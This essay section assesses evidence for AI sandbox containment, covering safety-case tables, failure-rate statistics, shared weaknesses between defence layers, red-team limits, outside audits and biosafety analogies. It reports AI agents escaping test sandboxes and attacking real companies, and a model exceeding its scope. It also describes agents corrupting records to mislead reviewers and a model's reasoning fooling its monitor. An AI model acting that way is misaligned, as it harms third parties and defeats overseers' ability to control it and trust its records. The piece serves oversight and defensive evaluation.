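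A physical gap offers similar certainty. A machine with no network cable and no radio can't send a request to a stranger's server, however capable the model on it is. But people can still carry files out, and the model has to run on the isolated machine. Outside evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's API, which requires a connection. With a real gap, the developer would have to send evaluators the model's weights or bring the evaluators to its laboratory. Hurel and colleagues identify model theft as one of the main risks of outside access, so developers would probably bring the evaluators in.

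Other claims about containment have to be limited in scope. Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for them that specifies the sandbox, the assumptions, the measurements and means of intervention, the scenarios that actually ran, and the remaining uncertainty. "In this exercise, on these machines, fewer than one run in 100,000 reaches an outside system" comes much closer to this form than "Our tests are safe", and evidence could show it to be false.

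### A safety case for one test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use them. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Each step needs its own justification. For example, if they divide a risk into parts, they have to show that the parts cover all of it, and if they use a test in place of the real world, they have to show that the test is representative. They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

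In their worked example, Goemans and colleagues argue from inability, meaning that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Developers mostly relied on this argument in 2024, but it cannot be used for a model that has already broken into real companies. Developers could instead argue that the model is trustworthy, but that is hard to defend when the same model stops in one situation and attacks in another. A containment case therefore has to rest mainly on what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, which is that the model cannot do the harm given the safeguards around it.

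Suppose a laboratory wants to run an offline hacking exercise and claims that "this test cannot harm a third party". The model could affect outsiders over a network during the run, or through something that leaves the test afterwards. A short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No machine has a route outside, except to the model's API | Connection attempts from every machine, including the targets, before and during the run | A shared service with its own internet connection |
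| The model cannot create a route | Current software updates; attacks on the sandbox by a model at least as capable | An unknown flaw; more agents than the attackers used |
| If a route opens, the run stops before anyone is harmed | Drills in which staff open a route and time the response | A single request that does the damage |
| Nothing in the exercise works on, or points to, a real system | A search for live credentials, real addresses and real company names | Somebody registers a matching name later |
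| Nothing harmful leaves afterwards | Records of wiped machines and storage; checks on exported files | Malicious code in a results file |
| The evidence describes the run that took place | A record of the settings, kept where the model can't change it | A change made after the checks |

Irregular's exercises would have failed on the first row if anyone had tried to connect from the machines inside them. OpenAI's July test would also have failed on that row, because its package service had an internet connection by design.

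Even with good evidence in every row, the word "cannot" would be too strong. The second claim depends on attackers who may have missed something, and the third on how quickly people react. The list may also be incomplete. A model that could talk to staff during the run might persuade one of them to do something for it, and no row covers that. The laboratory could add a row or rule out such conversations.

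A safety case also goes out of date. Goemans and colleagues want each one to include a procedure for revising it when circumstances change. A new model should count as such a change for a test environment. UK AISI learned this when it kept an old decision about internet access.

### The weakest piece of evidence

Strong evidence for five of these claims doesn't make up for having none for the sixth. Singh and colleagues turn this into a rule. A reviewer lists the kinds of evidence a claim requires, grades each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and gives the claim the lowest of those grades. A kind of evidence counts as absent if there is too little public information to grade it.

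The reviewer chooses from fifteen dimensions. Those most relevant here include containment, observability (whether the records capture what matters), reproducibility, and the ability to stage attacks and faults. The reviewer rates containment as strong only if someone has tested both the boundary and the means of intervening, and as moderate if it is documented and plausible but not fully validated.

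One of their examples concerns agents that do well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two benchmarks with imitation websites and tools. Complete records can make observability and reproducibility strong. But a claim that the agents are safe to use with real accounts also needs evidence that permission checks would contain them there. The benchmarks provide none, so the grade is "absent", and running more tasks wouldn't raise it. The evidence can still support the narrower claim that the agents complete tasks with the tools the sandbox gives them.

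The rule depends on honest and well-informed grading. Before the summer, a reviewer who read that Irregular's exercises were offline might have graded their containment as moderate, while one who tested the connections would have graded it as absent. An agent can also mislead the reviewer by corrupting the records. Singh and colleagues show that corrupting them raises the overall grade only if doing so hides all of the weakest points, so keeping evidence in several independent places makes the deception harder.

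Singh and colleagues stress that even strong grades throughout would not prove that the controls work together. The grade also doesn't give the probability that a sandbox will fail, and estimating that requires counting failures.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Anthropic first reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about four per 100,000. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, even if the runs were independent.

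Suppose Anthropic repairs its test environments and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is now below one in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be 0.99999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. Statisticians shorten this calculation with the rule of three: after *n* runs without a failure, the rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Anthropic would therefore need about 300,000 clean runs, more than twice as many as it first reviewed. If one run failed, it would need about 474,000 in total.

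Even then, the claim would be modest. At one failure per 100,000, a laboratory that did a million runs would expect ten intrusions.

The runs also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Four of Anthropic's six incident runs used the same exercise and hit the same company, so they were closer to one failure than to four. Suppose the 300,000 clean runs were 300 exercises repeated 1,000 times each, and that an exercise's set-up entirely determined whether it could fail. The laboratory would then have only 300 independent tests, and could claim only that fewer than 1% of such exercises were faulty.

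The rate also applies only to runs like those in the sample, and a new model, harness or supplier can change it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the tests in which Mythos 5, with internet access, exceeded its scope in nine of 43 runs. No number of clean offline runs would have ruled out this behavior.

A laboratory can make its incident rate look better by counting runs that had little chance of failing. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, evaluations unrelated to hacking and logs from helper agents. With seven incident runs in total, the rate was about 1.5 per 100 million transcripts, almost 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although the hacking tests had not become any safer.

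Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. Anthropic's first search found six of the seven incident runs. At that detection rate, a laboratory needs 350,000 apparently clean runs to support the same claim, or 600,000 if its search finds only half the failures.

### Two layers with a shared weakness

Defence in depth seems to be a quicker way to reach a low failure rate. By the rule of three, about 300 clean trials are enough to show that one layer fails less than 1% of the time. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both fail once in 10,000 runs.

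If a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers at once, that cause alone produces 10 joint failures in 10,000 runs. The remaining failures, 0.9% of runs for each layer, coincide by chance about 0.8 times in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, about 11 times the first estimate.

| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | Runs in which all layers fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
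| Two, fully independent | 1 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 10.8 |
| Three, with the same tenth shared by all | 10.0 |
| Two, with a hundredth of failures shared | 2.0 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps, while removing most of the shared causes makes joint failure about five times rarer. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, and the actual share would be hard to measure for a real sandbox because joint failures are rare.

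Shared causes are easy to find in the incidents of 2026. Mythos 5's biased reasoning led the model to continue and also led Anthropic's offline monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. In a robotics example from Singh and colleagues, a software stop command waits in the same blocked queue as the commands it is meant to override, so they would not count it as an independent safeguard. The early Opus 4.6 model's quit command likewise depended on a faulty harness.

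Agents also make the layers' failures dependent, because an agent skilled and persistent enough to get through one layer is more likely than most to get through the next. A second layer that fails in 1% of ordinary tests may fail much more often against the agents that reach it.

### What a failed attack proves

Red-teaming can reveal flaws in a sandbox by finding ways out of it. If the attackers fail to escape, the result applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and information.

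A weaker model's failures to escape a sandbox, however many, can reveal almost nothing about whether a stronger model could escape. If the sandbox's kernel has a flaw that only a very capable model could find, a weaker model might fail 10,000 times without coming near it. Such evidence can quickly become outdated. On UK AISI's container benchmark, Mythos Preview soon solved the tasks that every model in the first tests had failed.

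The risk of an escape also grows with the number of agents trying. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping. A red team that made 100 independent attempts would see no escape about 90% of the time and might conclude that the sandbox was sound. But if 1,200 such agents tried, roughly the number on OpenAI's message board, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got out, and it could then tell the others how.

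Outside testers are often short of time as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It warns that limited access and time can lead evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities. An evaluator with only a few days to attack a sandbox could also miss flaws in it.

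The best attacker for testing a sandbox is usually the model that the sandbox has to contain. But the sandbox must already work during that model's training, so a laboratory has to test it before the model exists. The laboratory can partly compensate by giving an older model inside information, as OpenAI did in its red-team tests, but nobody knows how much help would make up for the difference between two generations of models.

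### Who checks the evidence?

A developer that writes its own safety case also decides which evidence to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover whole companies, including models the public never uses.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and a wider view of the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord will probably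 have to start near the bottom of the scale.

These levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the strength of a sandbox, so a fourth-level audit could establish with great confidence that a sandbox leaks. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, since a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This would suit containment well, because changing a single setting can open a connection.

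The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack had good access but a narrow scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators could say whether any important removals remained unexplained. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation process or its planned repairs. Their work is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but it provides no assurance about the rebuilt sandbox.

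METR's October review of Anthropic had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The *Risk Report*, published in August, resembles a safety case. It argues through eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, and it describes the company's monitoring and sandboxing.

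Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The case for low risk is an inability argument, which weakens as models improve. It also concerns catastrophes, and a model that could not cause one might still break into a small company.

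After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could have graded the monitoring too high and, because of the weakest-link rule, the whole safety case too.

An outside review can also improve the argument it examines. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

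METR has since gained more access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. For its investigation of the four break-ins, METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

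Giving outside evaluators more access to confidential data can leave the public less able to check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. It also published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR on the redacted evidence, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

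A containment audit would need a different kind of access from most of these reviews. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, from asking a model questions to examining its weights and training. An auditor checking a sandbox might need little of this, but would need network diagrams, raw logs and permission to attack the test environment. A detailed description of the sandbox's weaknesses would be useful to a thief, or to an agent that found it, so the auditor's own systems would also need protection.

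### Containment in grades

Instead of writing a full safety case for every experiment, biologists often use a simpler system. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the most dangerous ones, which often have no vaccine or treatment. Each level requires specific working practices, equipment and building features. A laboratory chooses the level based on the organism and the planned work, and inspectors know what to look for.

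The lowest level of a similar scale for AI could cover a released model with its safeguards on, and the highest could cover thousands of agents running an unreleased model in a hacking test without cyber classifiers. A small testing firm could then follow a known list of requirements instead of designing its own. But a single number might be too crude, and UK AISI's separate grades for tools, host and network would fit AI better.

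The comparison with biology has limits. A biologist usually knows roughly how dangerous an organism is, whereas a laboratory tests a new model partly because it doesn't know what the model can do. Biologists can handle a poorly understood microbe at a higher containment level until they learn more. Under the same rule, every new frontier model would start at the highest level and move down only when evidence justified it, which would be slow and expensive. Unlike a virus, a model could also search for a way out of containment, or become more capable with more computing power.

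High containment grades do not prevent ordinary faults either. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the high-containment Pirbright site in England, probably through faulty drains that a research institute and a vaccine company shared. Two organisations also shared a faulty boundary in Irregular's exercises. A grading system for AI tests would have to require inspecting the environment's actual connections before each run, whatever its grade.
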